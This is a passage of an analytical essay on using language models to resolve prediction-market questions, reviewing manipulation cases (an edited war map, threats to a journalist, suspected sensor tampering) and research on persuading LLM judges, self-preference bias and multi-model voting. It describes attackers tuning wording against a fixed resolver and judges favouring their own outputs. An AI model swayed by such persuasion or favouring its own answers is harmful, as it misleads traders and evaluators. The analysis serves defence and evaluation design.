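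In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of November 15 to 16. It apologised and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began, but did not mention betting. 404 Media dates the false advance to before 10:48 UTC on November 15, earlier than the night the institute named.

Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that traders had put $1.3 million into the contract. The institute removed a researcher's name from its maps and website a day after issuing its statement. An unnamed source told the magazine that the institute had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this. The timing is suspicious, but none of these accounts shows that the person who made the edit had placed a bet or taken money from someone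 who had.

A language model would probably have made the same mistake. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21* reproduces the rules of a sister contract. Under those rules, the town counted as captured if the map showed any part of a certain intersection in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost the territory. Assuming the earlier contract used the same test, a model that read it literally would have answered Yes, and a more capable model would have been no less likely to. A model that compared the map with other reports might have noticed the error, but those reports did not count under the rule.

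### A reporter and a thermometer

Traders can also pressure the people who write the sources. On March 10, 2026, the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had landed in open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Fabian (2026) describes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* how people who had bet on No pressed him to write that Israel had intercepted the missile.

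When Fabian refused to change his report, some bettors threatened his life. One offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him to change it. Someone also circulated a forged email in which Fabian seemed to admit that the report was wrong. He did not alter the article, and Polymarket banned the accounts involved. A resolver that read only the article would have been unaffected, but one that also searched social media could have found the forged email and taken it for a correction.

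According to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, Polymarket users won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris on two occasions in April 2026. The French weather service inspected its station at Charles de Gaulle airport and filed a complaint for tampering. On both occasions, betting was more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The complaint does not prove tampering, but if someone did tamper with the sensor, even a resolver that fetched the official temperature directly would have reported a false reading.

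### Bribing the model or corrupting its sources

In his a16z crypto essay, Hall proposes locking in the model and prompt when a contract opens, partly to guard against bribery. He points out that a model has no stake in the outcome and takes no payments, so an attacker would have to corrupt the sources or influence the model's training data long in advance. Hall considers both more costly and less certain than bribing a resolver or editing a map.

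The comparison with a map is odd, because editing a map is one way to corrupt a source. A fixed model that relied on the institute's map would have treated the false advance as real. Hall accepts this later in the essay and recommends using several varied sources instead of one.

Nor does uncertainty always deter an attacker. Suppose someone buys N contracts at a price of c dollars each, every contract pays $1 if the resolver answers Yes, and planting false evidence costs K. If s is the probability that the resolver then answers Yes, the expected profit is

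N(s − c) − K

Responsible Statecraft reports that some bets on Myrnohrad could return a profit of up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents per contract. At that price, $300 would buy contracts worth about $100,000 if the answer were Yes, if enough were for sale. An attack with a 5% chance of success would then have an expected profit of about $4,700, before subtracting the cost of carrying it out. Unlikely outcomes are therefore the most tempting to fake, although few people may be willing to sell contracts on them, which limits how many an attacker can buy.

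Fixing the model in advance also lets attackers test their wording on it. Leite and colleagues tested an attacker who could query the fact-checker and choose the most damaging version of each claim. Even with correct evidence, the fact-checker accepted 76% of the short false claims it had previously rejected, compared with 7% when the attacker chose a technique at random. Someone who knows a contract's model and prompt could similarly test how the model responds to different articles or posts. Such tests would be less reliable against a model that searches the live web, because the attacker cannot control everything it finds.

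Using a fixed model as the resolver would still remove a conflict of interest, since many of UMA's voters also have Polymarket accounts. It helps most when many independent sources report the facts and the main worry is a resolver with money at stake. It offers little protection against false evidence when a single map, reporter or thermometer determines the outcome.

### How well the defences work

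Researchers have tested some possible defences, but not on forecasting questions. The simplest is to tell the model to ignore persuasion. Hwang and colleagues instructed Qwen 2.5 14B to disregard any attempt to win a higher score, which partly reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did not help against appeals to identity or reciprocity. Having the model reason step by step before scoring tended to make it more susceptible, because it repeated the persuasive language in its justification.

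Cai and colleagues had more success with instructions about how to judge. Telling ten models to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and making them answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. A 25% increase in the average for all 14 judges would raise their rejection rate from about 30% to 37%, still below the 42% they achieved without any explanation. The conservative instruction also raised one model's rate by 23 percentage points but lowered another's by one, so developers need to test such prompts on the model they plan to use.

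Removing the advocacy before the model sees it should be more reliable. But in Cai and colleagues' experiment, judges shown the answer alone rejected about 13 percentage points more of the wrong answers and also about 11 points more of the right ones than judges that saw the advocacy too. Removing the advocacy would also discard any useful evidence it contains. A compromise is to pass on the links and factual claims without the argument around them and have the resolver check each claim itself. This seems promising, but none of these experiments tested it.

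Another safeguard is to have the resolver accept a claim only if it can quote a supporting passage from a source the rules allow. In the closest measurement, Leite and colleagues compared fact-checking with and without evidence and found that correct evidence cut the acceptance of reworded false claims from 31% to 7%. They supplied the evidence themselves, so a resolver that has to find its own quotations would probably gain less. If only published reports counted as sources, the rule would have kept the forged email out of the missile verdict. It would not have helped with the map, because the allowed source was wrong.

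When two sides argue, a resolver can judge the case twice and swap their order the second time. Carro and colleagues swapped the order because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks last. Swapping does not remove the effect of persuasive wording. Hwang and colleagues also reversed the order, and the appeal to consistency still gained six percentage points. A stricter test would have one model write the best case for Yes and another the best case for No, show each to the resolver separately, and check whether the verdict matches whichever case was shown. If it does, the resolver should not decide the question alone.

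False sources need different remedies, mostly in the resolution criteria. A rule can require two sources that gathered their information separately. Counting outlets is not enough, because several may repeat the same reporter. For example, an Indian business site was already quoting Fabian, according to a complaint from one of the people pressing him. For temperatures, a second weather station nearby would serve the same purpose, as long as the rule states what happens when the two stations disagree.

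Waiting until the next morning would have prevented the mistake over Myrnohrad, because the false advance was gone from the map by then. The rule deliberately ignored later changes on the battlefield, so it would have to distinguish those from corrections to the map. The Institute for the Study of War has since begun putting a note on the map while its staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final, so a contract could accept only the final version.

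## When the resolver is also a forecaster

Forecasts can sway a resolver too, including forecasts it made itself. Developers use the same few language models to predict events and to decide later what happened, so a model can score its own predictions.

Using a forecaster as the resolver can distort results in several ways. A resolver that finds little evidence may fall back on its own prediction. A grader may favour answers that resemble its own. Designers may build forecasts or market prices into the resolution process. Forecasters may learn to predict the resolver's decision instead of the event.

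### When the evidence runs out

Suppose one model thought it 70% likely that the EU or Italy would publish a tender for an undersea cable, and another thought it 20% likely. Each later runs a search that would find a published tender only 30% of the time, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the first model should now put the probability of a tender at 62% and the second at 15%, so the same search result leaves one leaning towards Yes and the other towards No. If the search would find a published tender 99% of the time, the first model's probability would drop to about 2%, and both would answer No.

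If a model forecasts 70% on a question and then resolves it Yes, its forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, while a rival's 20% forecast gets 0.64. The resolver's expectations matter most when its search is weak. Resolvers that find nothing tend to answer No whatever they expected, so expectations are more likely to affect the resolution when the search finds a partly relevant report, such as news that officials are preparing a tender. A model that expected Yes may accept the report as sufficient, while one that expected No may reject it.

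The nearest measurements come from language models used as graders. When *Judging Against the Reference* replaced the reference answers to science questions with randomly chosen ones, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A Qwen3 model lost 49 percentage points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 14. But prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not solve the problem, nor did examples or more detailed instructions.

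*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when grading answers. It warns that stronger models may be worse, because GPT-5.2 did badly on a related test with conflicting information. That test did not involve grading, so GPT-5's small drop is better evidence about how stronger models grade. A model's expectation about a recent event should also be weaker than its memory of a textbook fact, so the large drops probably overstate the danger for forecasting questions.

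### How a wrong verdict moves the scores

Suppose an event did not happen but the resolver records Yes. A forecaster who gave it probability p should have had a squared error of p² and gets (1 − p)² instead. The change is

(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p

If forecaster A gave probability a and forecaster B gave a lower probability b, the mistake moves their scores apart, in A's favour, by

(1 − 2b) − (1 − 2a) = 2(a − b)

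The shift is twice the gap between the two forecasts. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.3, it is 0.60:

| | A's squared error (forecast 0.6) | B's squared error (forecast 0.3) | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict: No | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Wrong verdict: Yes | 0.16 | 0.49 | −0.33 |

If the resolver instead records No for an event that happened, the shift is equally large but favours the lower forecast.

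Over a whole question set, let w be the share of questions with wrong verdicts, all favouring the same forecaster, and d the average gap between the forecasts on those questions. The difference between the two average scores then shifts by 2wd. With 2% wrong verdicts and forecasts 0.3 apart,

2 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.012

Mistakes that favour one forecaster offset mistakes that favour the other. For example, if the forecasts are equally far apart on each question, mistakes on 3% of the questions in one direction and 1% in the other have the same effect as mistakes on 2% in one direction.

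### Gemini 3 Pro in both roles

In the study by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was the main resolver and also the best forecaster, with a Brier score 0.015 better than GPT-5's. A shift of 0.012 would account for four-fifths of that lead. If the two models' forecasts were 0.3 apart, wrong verdicts on 2.5% of the questions, or about 37 of the 1,499, would account for all of it.

This calculation shows only what could happen. In the 100 questions that an expert checked, one of the two wrong Yes-or-No verdicts was wrongly Yes and the other wrongly No, so they show no general lean towards either answer. Both errors could still have favoured Gemini if it gave a higher probability than the other model on the question wrongly resolved Yes and a lower one on the question wrongly resolved No. Comparing the two models' forecasts on those questions would show whether this happened, but two cases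 are too few to establish a pattern.

Some features of the study make a large bias less likely. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 forecast from the same research, which GPT-5 had gathered in October 2025, and the resolver ran new web searches in January. Gemini's verdicts therefore did not rely on searches it had run for its own forecasts. Two older Gemini models also scored worse than GPT-5 Mini, so being in the same family as the resolver did not guarantee a good score. But those two models used research by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have lowered their scores.

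Bosse and colleagues also redrew their sample of questions 10,000 times, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, so its lead probably doesn't depend on which questions happened to be in the set. Redrawing the sample does not test for bias in the verdicts, because every redrawn sample reuses the original verdicts.

The tiebreaker, Claude Opus 4.5, provided a partial outside check on the three Gemini agents. When only two of them agreed, it overruled that majority 26% of the time. Those were the hardest cases, so it would presumably have overruled a far smaller share of the 1,368 unanimous verdicts. But even if it had overruled only 2% of them, about 27 verdicts would have changed.

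### Whether models favour their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then judged unlabelled summaries written by themselves, each other and people. All three favoured their own summaries in direct comparisons. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it rose with their ability to recognise it, which the researchers took as evidence that recognition causes the preference.

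A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated out the cases in which a judge preferred its own answer even though it was objectively worse, and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. Stronger models produced fewer wrong answers but were more biased towards their own answers when those were wrong. For open-ended answers, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent quality score from the score a judge gives its own answer.

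These methods don't control for question difficulty. A model that answered a question wrongly will probably also find answers to that question hard to judge, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by measuring how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer over a better one, and how often it does so when its answer is replaced with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

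With this control, about 10% of the self-preference found by earlier methods remained. On news summaries like those in the original study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior ones, which seriously weakens the original finding. But Qwen 2.5 72B still showed the bias on one multiple-choice test, where it voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more than for other models' wrong answers.

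Newer models still show a bias toward their own output, even with objective criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether programs would pass automated tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, yet it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 seldom passed other models' failing programs. GPT-5 may also have repeated the misunderstanding that caused the fault, which would not require any preference for its own work. On HealthBench, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points, measured against a majority vote of five models.

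The most recent test is by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

Bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

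Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models showed this bias, which averaged 1.22 places. They cannot all have been right, because every ranking contains the same eight places. The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they were probably not just favouring familiar names. A simpler explanation is that a model that rates a treatment as effective will both recommend it and give high scores to answers that recommend it. The effect on the scores is the same whether the bias comes from agreement about treatment or from recognising a style.

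A model resolving an ordinary Yes-or-No question does not need to see any forecasts, so it has no forecast of its own to favour. But the beliefs behind its forecast can still affect how it resolves the question. A model that read "permanent" loosely when forecasting the Iran peace contract would probably read it loosely again when resolving it. The risk of bias is greater when forecasters answer in free text, because the model must then read each forecast to grade it, and one of them may be its own.

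### A market price as a veto

UMA's Truth Bot deliberately checks its answers against other people's forecasts. It rejects its own answer if Polymarket's price implies a probability of 85% or more for the opposite outcome. Suppose a sports data feed swaps two teams' scores and the bot concludes that the home team lost. Traders who watched the game have already pushed the price of a home win to 98 cents, so the check stops the error. UMA reports that this check catches bad price readings and malformed league data.

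Whether a price should outweigh an answer depends on how reliable the answer is. Let m be the probability that the market gives to the opposite outcome, and s the share of the bot's answers that are right before the check. If the market's probabilities are accurate and its errors are independent of the bot's, the answer is more likely wrong than right when

m(1 − s) > (1 − m)s

which simplifies to m > s. For a bot that is right 95% of the time, a price of 90% against its answer is not enough, because the answer would still be right in 68% of such cases. A threshold of 85% is therefore low for an accurate bot. It makes sense if a rejection only causes another look at the evidence, which is what happens in the first few rounds. After four failures, however, the bot reports Too Early.

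Checking the bot's answer against the market price removes errors that traders notice, but it lets through errors they share and can entrench them. Suppose an agency publishes a tender on a little-known website, most traders miss it, and the price of No stays at 90 cents. The bot finds the tender and answers Yes, but the check rejects the answer four times because it conflicts with the price, and the bot reports Too Early. Traders who follow the bot see no reason to change their minds, so the price stays where it is and the next attempt ends the same way. If the bot had also missed the tender and answered No, its answer would have passed at once.

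The market price can also be a forecast of the verdict, as it was in the last days of the Zelensky contract. A resolver that consulted the price then would have learned only what verdict people expected. In a thinly traded market, someone could buy enough contracts to push the price past 85% and block a correct answer.

In the version UMA described in July 2025, a veto could delay the bot's posts but not an official proposal. UMA was also exploring whether to start the bot automatically once prices suggest that a market is ready to settle. The bot would then be slowest to check events that traders wrongly consider unresolved. It would be safer for the resolver to record its verdict and evidence before it sees the price. A conflict between the verdict and the price would then trigger a new search but not block the result.

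### Predicting the resolver instead of the event

Forecasters can allow for a resolver's known errors, just as traders can price them in, even if the resolver never sees their forecasts. If the resolver will record Yes with probability v, a forecast of x has an expected Brier score of

v(1 − x)² + (1 − v)x² = v(1 − v) + (x − v)²

The best forecast is therefore v, the probability of a recorded Yes, rather than the probability of the event. Suppose an obscure event has a 30% chance of happening, and the resolver misses three in ten such events but never records one that didn't happen. Then v is 0.21. A forecaster who correctly says 30% will score worse than one who says 21%, by an average of (0.30 − 0.21)² = 0.0081 per question, which is more than half of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.

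People have to study a resolver to gain this advantage. A forecasting model built on the same language model as the resolver may have it from the start, since the two tend to interpret rules the same way and overlook the same sources. Training can also give any forecaster this advantage if it treats the resolver's verdicts as the correct answers.

### Training forecasters on labels made by models

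In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster almost entirely on such labels. DeepSeek v3 read about 248,000 news articles and wrote up to three questions for each, taking the answers from that article alone. One sample question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. Llama 4 Maverick then checked the questions, discarded those that the article did not clearly answer, and kept the best of the rest. About 52,000 questions remained after further filtering.

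The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. The forecaster gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. The reward is

2 − (1 − q)² for a right answer

−q² for a wrong answer

When a correct answer is marked wrong, because the label is wrong or the grader fails to recognise the answer, the forecaster loses 1 + 2q, where q is its stated confidence. The loss is 2.6 at 80% confidence and 1.4 at 20%, so confident correct answers lose the most. Random mistakes mainly slow learning, but systematic ones train the model to give the answers that the labeller would give.

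In this project, more than 40% of the questions that had passed the first filters contained their own answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After these leaked answers were removed, training improved the forecaster, and applying all the filters gave better results with a third as many questions.

Qwen3 4B, a model related to the forecaster, graded its answers during training, while Llama 4 Scout graded them in the final tests. Using different graders reduced the risk that the forecaster had merely learned to exploit Qwen's leniency, because much of the improvement should then have disappeared under Llama's grading. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them right at least 95% of the time. The forecaster also had the highest accuracy of the models tested on 86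 questions from FutureX, a benchmark that other researchers built. This is good evidence that it learned something about events and not only about the models that made its labels.

The project's main test is less informative about obscure events. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that Grok 4.1 Fast could answer with a web search, which removed 15% of the drafts, and then filtered the rest by date and by hand, leaving 302. They used the search check to remove unanswerable questions, but it also removed events that a model cannot find, which are the events where a forecaster trained to imitate a resolver would be least accurate.

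### Markets that need no outside verdict

Some questions have no observable outcome, such as how many jobs a policy created compared with what would have happened without it. Economists and computer scientists have designed markets for these questions that pay forecasters based on other people's reports. These designs deliberately link resolution to forecasts, and the problem is to give forecasters an incentive to report honestly.

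Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let participants report probabilities one after another, each seeing the earlier reports. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last report then takes the place of the outcome. If it gives Yes a probability of r, someone who moved the forecast from y to x receives

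r log(x/y) + (1 − r) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

A participant who raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains about 0.17 if the last report is 0.8 and loses about 0.17 if it is 0.4. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, because they are too close to the end for this payment to keep their reports honest.

Participants may try to mislead whoever reports last. A participant earns more if the last report is both close to their own and near 0 or 1, so they may gain by exaggerating. Honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest and enough people with independent information report afterwards, because their information outweighs any exaggeration. By the paper's formula, keeping the distortion below one percentage point takes 11 later reports if each person has a private clue that points the right way 90% of the time, and 45 if the clues are right 70% of the time.

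The participants must also start with the same beliefs and update them rationally. If everyone ignores their information and repeats the same number, nobody earns anything, but nobody gains by moving the forecast either, so this unattractive outcome remains possible. A market of language models would have particular trouble meeting the independence condition, since copies of one model that read the same articles add little to each other's reports.

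An ordinary market that pays out at its own final price lacks these safeguards. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organisers settled at final prices because the replications took too long. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had expected a normal settlement, so their success is not evidence that people would forecast honestly if they knew the market would settle at its own final price. Srinivasan and colleagues name real-world tests as the most important next step for their own design.

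Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, base the verdict on evidence instead of beliefs. The authors include staff of Gensyn, the company behind the Delphi platform. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task. Traders can bet, submit test questions as evidence, or do both. The market closes once it has K pieces of evidence. It then picks a winner at random, with chances that depend on the share of the evidence supporting each model. For two models with shares θ₁ and θ₂, the first wins with probability

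1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ))

The temperature τ controls how much the evidence counts. A trader who holds many test questions could submit only those that help their bet, but a high temperature leaves little to gain from this because no single trader's evidence changes the odds much. If a trader holds n of the K pieces of evidence, withholding some of them shifts the probabilities by a total of at most n/(Kτ) across all the options. When τ is large enough compared with the biggest trader's share of the evidence, submitting everything and betting honestly is nearly the best strategy whatever the other traders do.

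This protection can make the verdict almost arbitrary. If the biggest trader holds 5 of 100 test questions and the designer wants to limit the shift to 0.05, the temperature must be at least 1. At that temperature, a model that answers 70 questions correctly beats one that answers 60 with a probability of only 52.5%. Even a model that answers all 100 correctly beats one that answers none only 73% of the time. Hossain and colleagues accept this loss of sharpness and note that whoever set up the market can count the evidence directly. The bets are then forecasts of a weighted lottery, and the collected test questions are more useful than the bets.

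Someone must also check that the evidence is sound. The paper proposes using a language model for this and letting traders put up money to dispute its decisions. If that model is related to one of the competing models, self-preference could return by influencing which evidence it accepts.

A simpler design is to pay forecasters for predicting what a trusted person will conclude. Suppose a historian has time to examine only 10 of the 100 claims in a book. Forecasters predict the historian's conclusion on all 100, and a random draw then determines which 10 the historian examines and which forecasts earn money. Since forecasters don't know in advance which claims will count, they have reason to take care over every one. Under a proper scoring rule, they get their best expected score by reporting what they truly believe the historian will conclude.

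Forecasters' predictions of the historian's verdict match their beliefs about the claim itself only if they trust the historian to be unbiased and well informed. Forecasters who know that the historian dislikes a certain theory will earn more by allowing for that bias. The historian must also reach a conclusion before seeing the forecasts, or a confident group could bring about the verdict it predicted. The historian can still use the forecasters' sources if someone first removes the forecasters' probabilities and opinions.

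### How to test for the bias

The most direct test is to swap the resolver. A GPT model could resolve all 1,499 of Bosse and colleagues' questions from the same saved evidence that Gemini used. If Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is larger under Gemini's verdicts than under GPT's, at least one resolver favours its own family. Only the questions the two resolvers disagree on can change the lead, so people would need to check only those to find out which resolver is wrong. If the resolvers disagreed on 5% of the questions, people would have 75 to check, which would take about 16 hours at 13 minutes each.

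A swap cannot reveal mistakes that both resolvers make. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test, but cautions that models from different companies learn from overlapping text. People therefore also need to check some questions on which the resolvers agree. The best questions to check are those on which the forecasts differed widely, because a wrong verdict there changes the scores most.

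A developer can test whether forecasts influence a resolver by giving it the same evidence with no forecast, with an invented forecast of 10%, and with one of 90%. The verdict should be the same each time. Repeating the run without a forecast would show how often the verdict changes by chance. Attributing the same forecast first to the resolver and then to another model would show whether it favors its own forecasts or defers to forecasts in general.

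Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests a further comparison for free-text forecasts, in which the grader marks its own wrong forecast and another model's equally wrong forecast on the same question. If it accepts both equally often, it is a poor judge of that question, and a more accurate grader should help. If it accepts its own more often, even an accurate grader may need to be kept from grading its own forecasts.

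## Using several models and passing doubtful questions to people

Besides using a second resolver to check the first for bias, a developer can have several models resolve every question and vote, and pass the questions on which they disagree to people. Kota tested both ideas by giving three models from different companies the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions, 41% of which had resolved Yes.

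The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the methods and GPT-4o in the results tables.

### A small gain from voting

| Method | Questions right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 966 | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 979 | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 980 | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 986 | 82.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 992 | 83.4% |
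| Vote after discussion | 905 | 76.1% |

The confidence-weighted vote gives more weight to answers with higher stated confidence, so one answer with very high confidence can outweigh two opposing answers with low confidence. The weighting changed only eight of the majority's verdicts, and seven of those changes were improvements.

Kota calls the improvement over the best single model statistically significant, but the published tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with discussion. The missing comparison can be worked out from the error rates and correlations in the thesis. The vote was split on 211 questions:

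| Lone dissenter | Questions | Dissenter right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 101 | 47 | 54 |
| Llama | 66 | 23 | 43 |
| DeepSeek | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Using the majority vote instead of DeepSeek alone changes 44 verdicts, 25 for the better and 19 for the worse, a difference that could easily be luck. The weighted vote adds six more right answers, but the total gain could still plausibly be due to chance.

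The effect of voting also varied by subject. On 311 political questions, the weighted vote was right 79.4% of the time and the best single model 76.2%. On 80 election questions, the vote was right 91.3% of the time and the best single model 95.0%, because the other two models sometimes outvoted it when it was correct.

### Why three models are not three independent judges

Voting should help a great deal if the voters make unrelated mistakes. When three judges are each right with probability p, independently of each other, the majority is right with probability

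p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges were each right 82% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Kota's models fell far short of this because they tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical) was 0.53 for the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 for the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. All three models were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven expected if their errors had been independent.

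Those 114 questions limit the accuracy of any voting scheme. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a method that picks one of the models' answers must fail when every answer is wrong. The highest possible accuracy for Kota's three models was therefore 90.4%, and reaching it would have required knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen found that programs trained to choose the right model for each question achieved almost none of the possible gain.

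A developer might hope to fix this by choosing more varied models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that suggests how much this can achieve. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that are each wrong 18% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, are both wrong on 12.1% of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 reduces this only to 10.6%. Keeping the correlation at 0.6 but cutting each model's error rate to 10% reduces the share to 6.4%. Making the models more accurate therefore helps more than making their errors slightly less correlated.

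Gorbett and colleagues found much the same pattern in 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They used small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in mixed-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type of classifier, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

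Adding more models does not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The reference verdict for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation ρ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

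k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes barely helped, and having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. For Kota's models, whose average correlation was 0.60, the formula gives 1.4 votes. An unlimited number of models with that correlation would give only 1.7.

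A large panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

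*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared mistakes, covering more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to Yes-or-No forecasting questions, which have only one wrong answer. In the survey, more accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. So newer resolvers should make fewer mistakes than Kota's, but they may share a larger fraction of them.

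*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 Metaculus questions. But the models were forecasting, and each error was the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. If an event that everyone considers unlikely happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction. Even if two forecasters always gave the true probability, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The figure therefore overstates how much the models share avoidable mistakes.

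Some of the correlation in Kota's test came from the design. All three models read the same search results, so any fact the search missed was unavailable to all of them. Separate searches might make their errors less alike, but would not help with facts that are hard for any agent to find. The three Gemini agents in the study by Bosse and colleagues searched separately, and all three still got the question about Venezuelan sanctions wrong.

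### Whether discussion made the models worse

Kota also let the models discuss each question. Each model answered alone in the first round. In the second, it read the other two models' answers and reasoning, without their names, and could revise its answer before the vote. Accuracy was 76.1%, and the models got 81 fewer questions right than in the plain majority vote.

The counts in Kota's thesis rule out persuasion as the main cause of the fall, although Kota argues that confidently wrong models led correct ones to change their answers. The models gave 3,567 second-round verdicts, three for each question, and only 88 were revisions. Of these, 45 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 43 did the opposite. Even if every harmful revision had made the group wrong on another question and no helpful one had made it right, the loss would have been 45 questions, not 81.

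The models must therefore have been worse before they read each other's arguments. Undoing the revisions gives each model's accuracy in the first round:

| Model | In the independent vote | First round, before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.3% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek | 82.4% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama | 81.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% |

Each model's accuracy fell by five to seven percentage points before the discussion began, and the discussion then changed it by less than one point. The early loss also appears in the unanimous verdicts. When the models voted independently, they agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on 114 of them. In the first round of the discussion experiment, they agreed on 1,002 and were wrong on 198, and these 84 extra mistakes account for the whole gap.

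Kota describes the first round as identical to the independent vote, but the prompts differed. The discussion prompt told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided" and to reason step by step in detail. The word "only" may have made them less willing to draw inferences from thin evidence, which would produce more wrong No verdicts. The confusion over which OpenAI model took part cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because DeepSeek and Llama became less accurate too. Running the independent vote again with the discussion prompt would show whether the prompt caused the drop. The change in prompt may also explain why the models answered linked questions less consistently after discussion.

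Persuasion may still have caused some errors in the experiment. The OpenAI model made 26 revisions for the worse and 16 for the better. Kota takes this as a sign that the most independent model was the easiest to talk out of a correct answer, but an imbalance of that size could be due to chance. DeepSeek, by contrast, made nine revisions for the better and three for the worse.

The second-round prompt also told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific mistake or overlooked evidence. This probably kept revisions rare, and a looser prompt might have produced more revisions, both good and bad. The results do show that this kind of discussion required an extra round of computation and brought no overall benefit. Kota suggests keeping discussion for questions about companies, where it scored 68% against 58% for the weighted vote, but that difference comes from five questions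 out of 50.

### Choosing which questions to escalate

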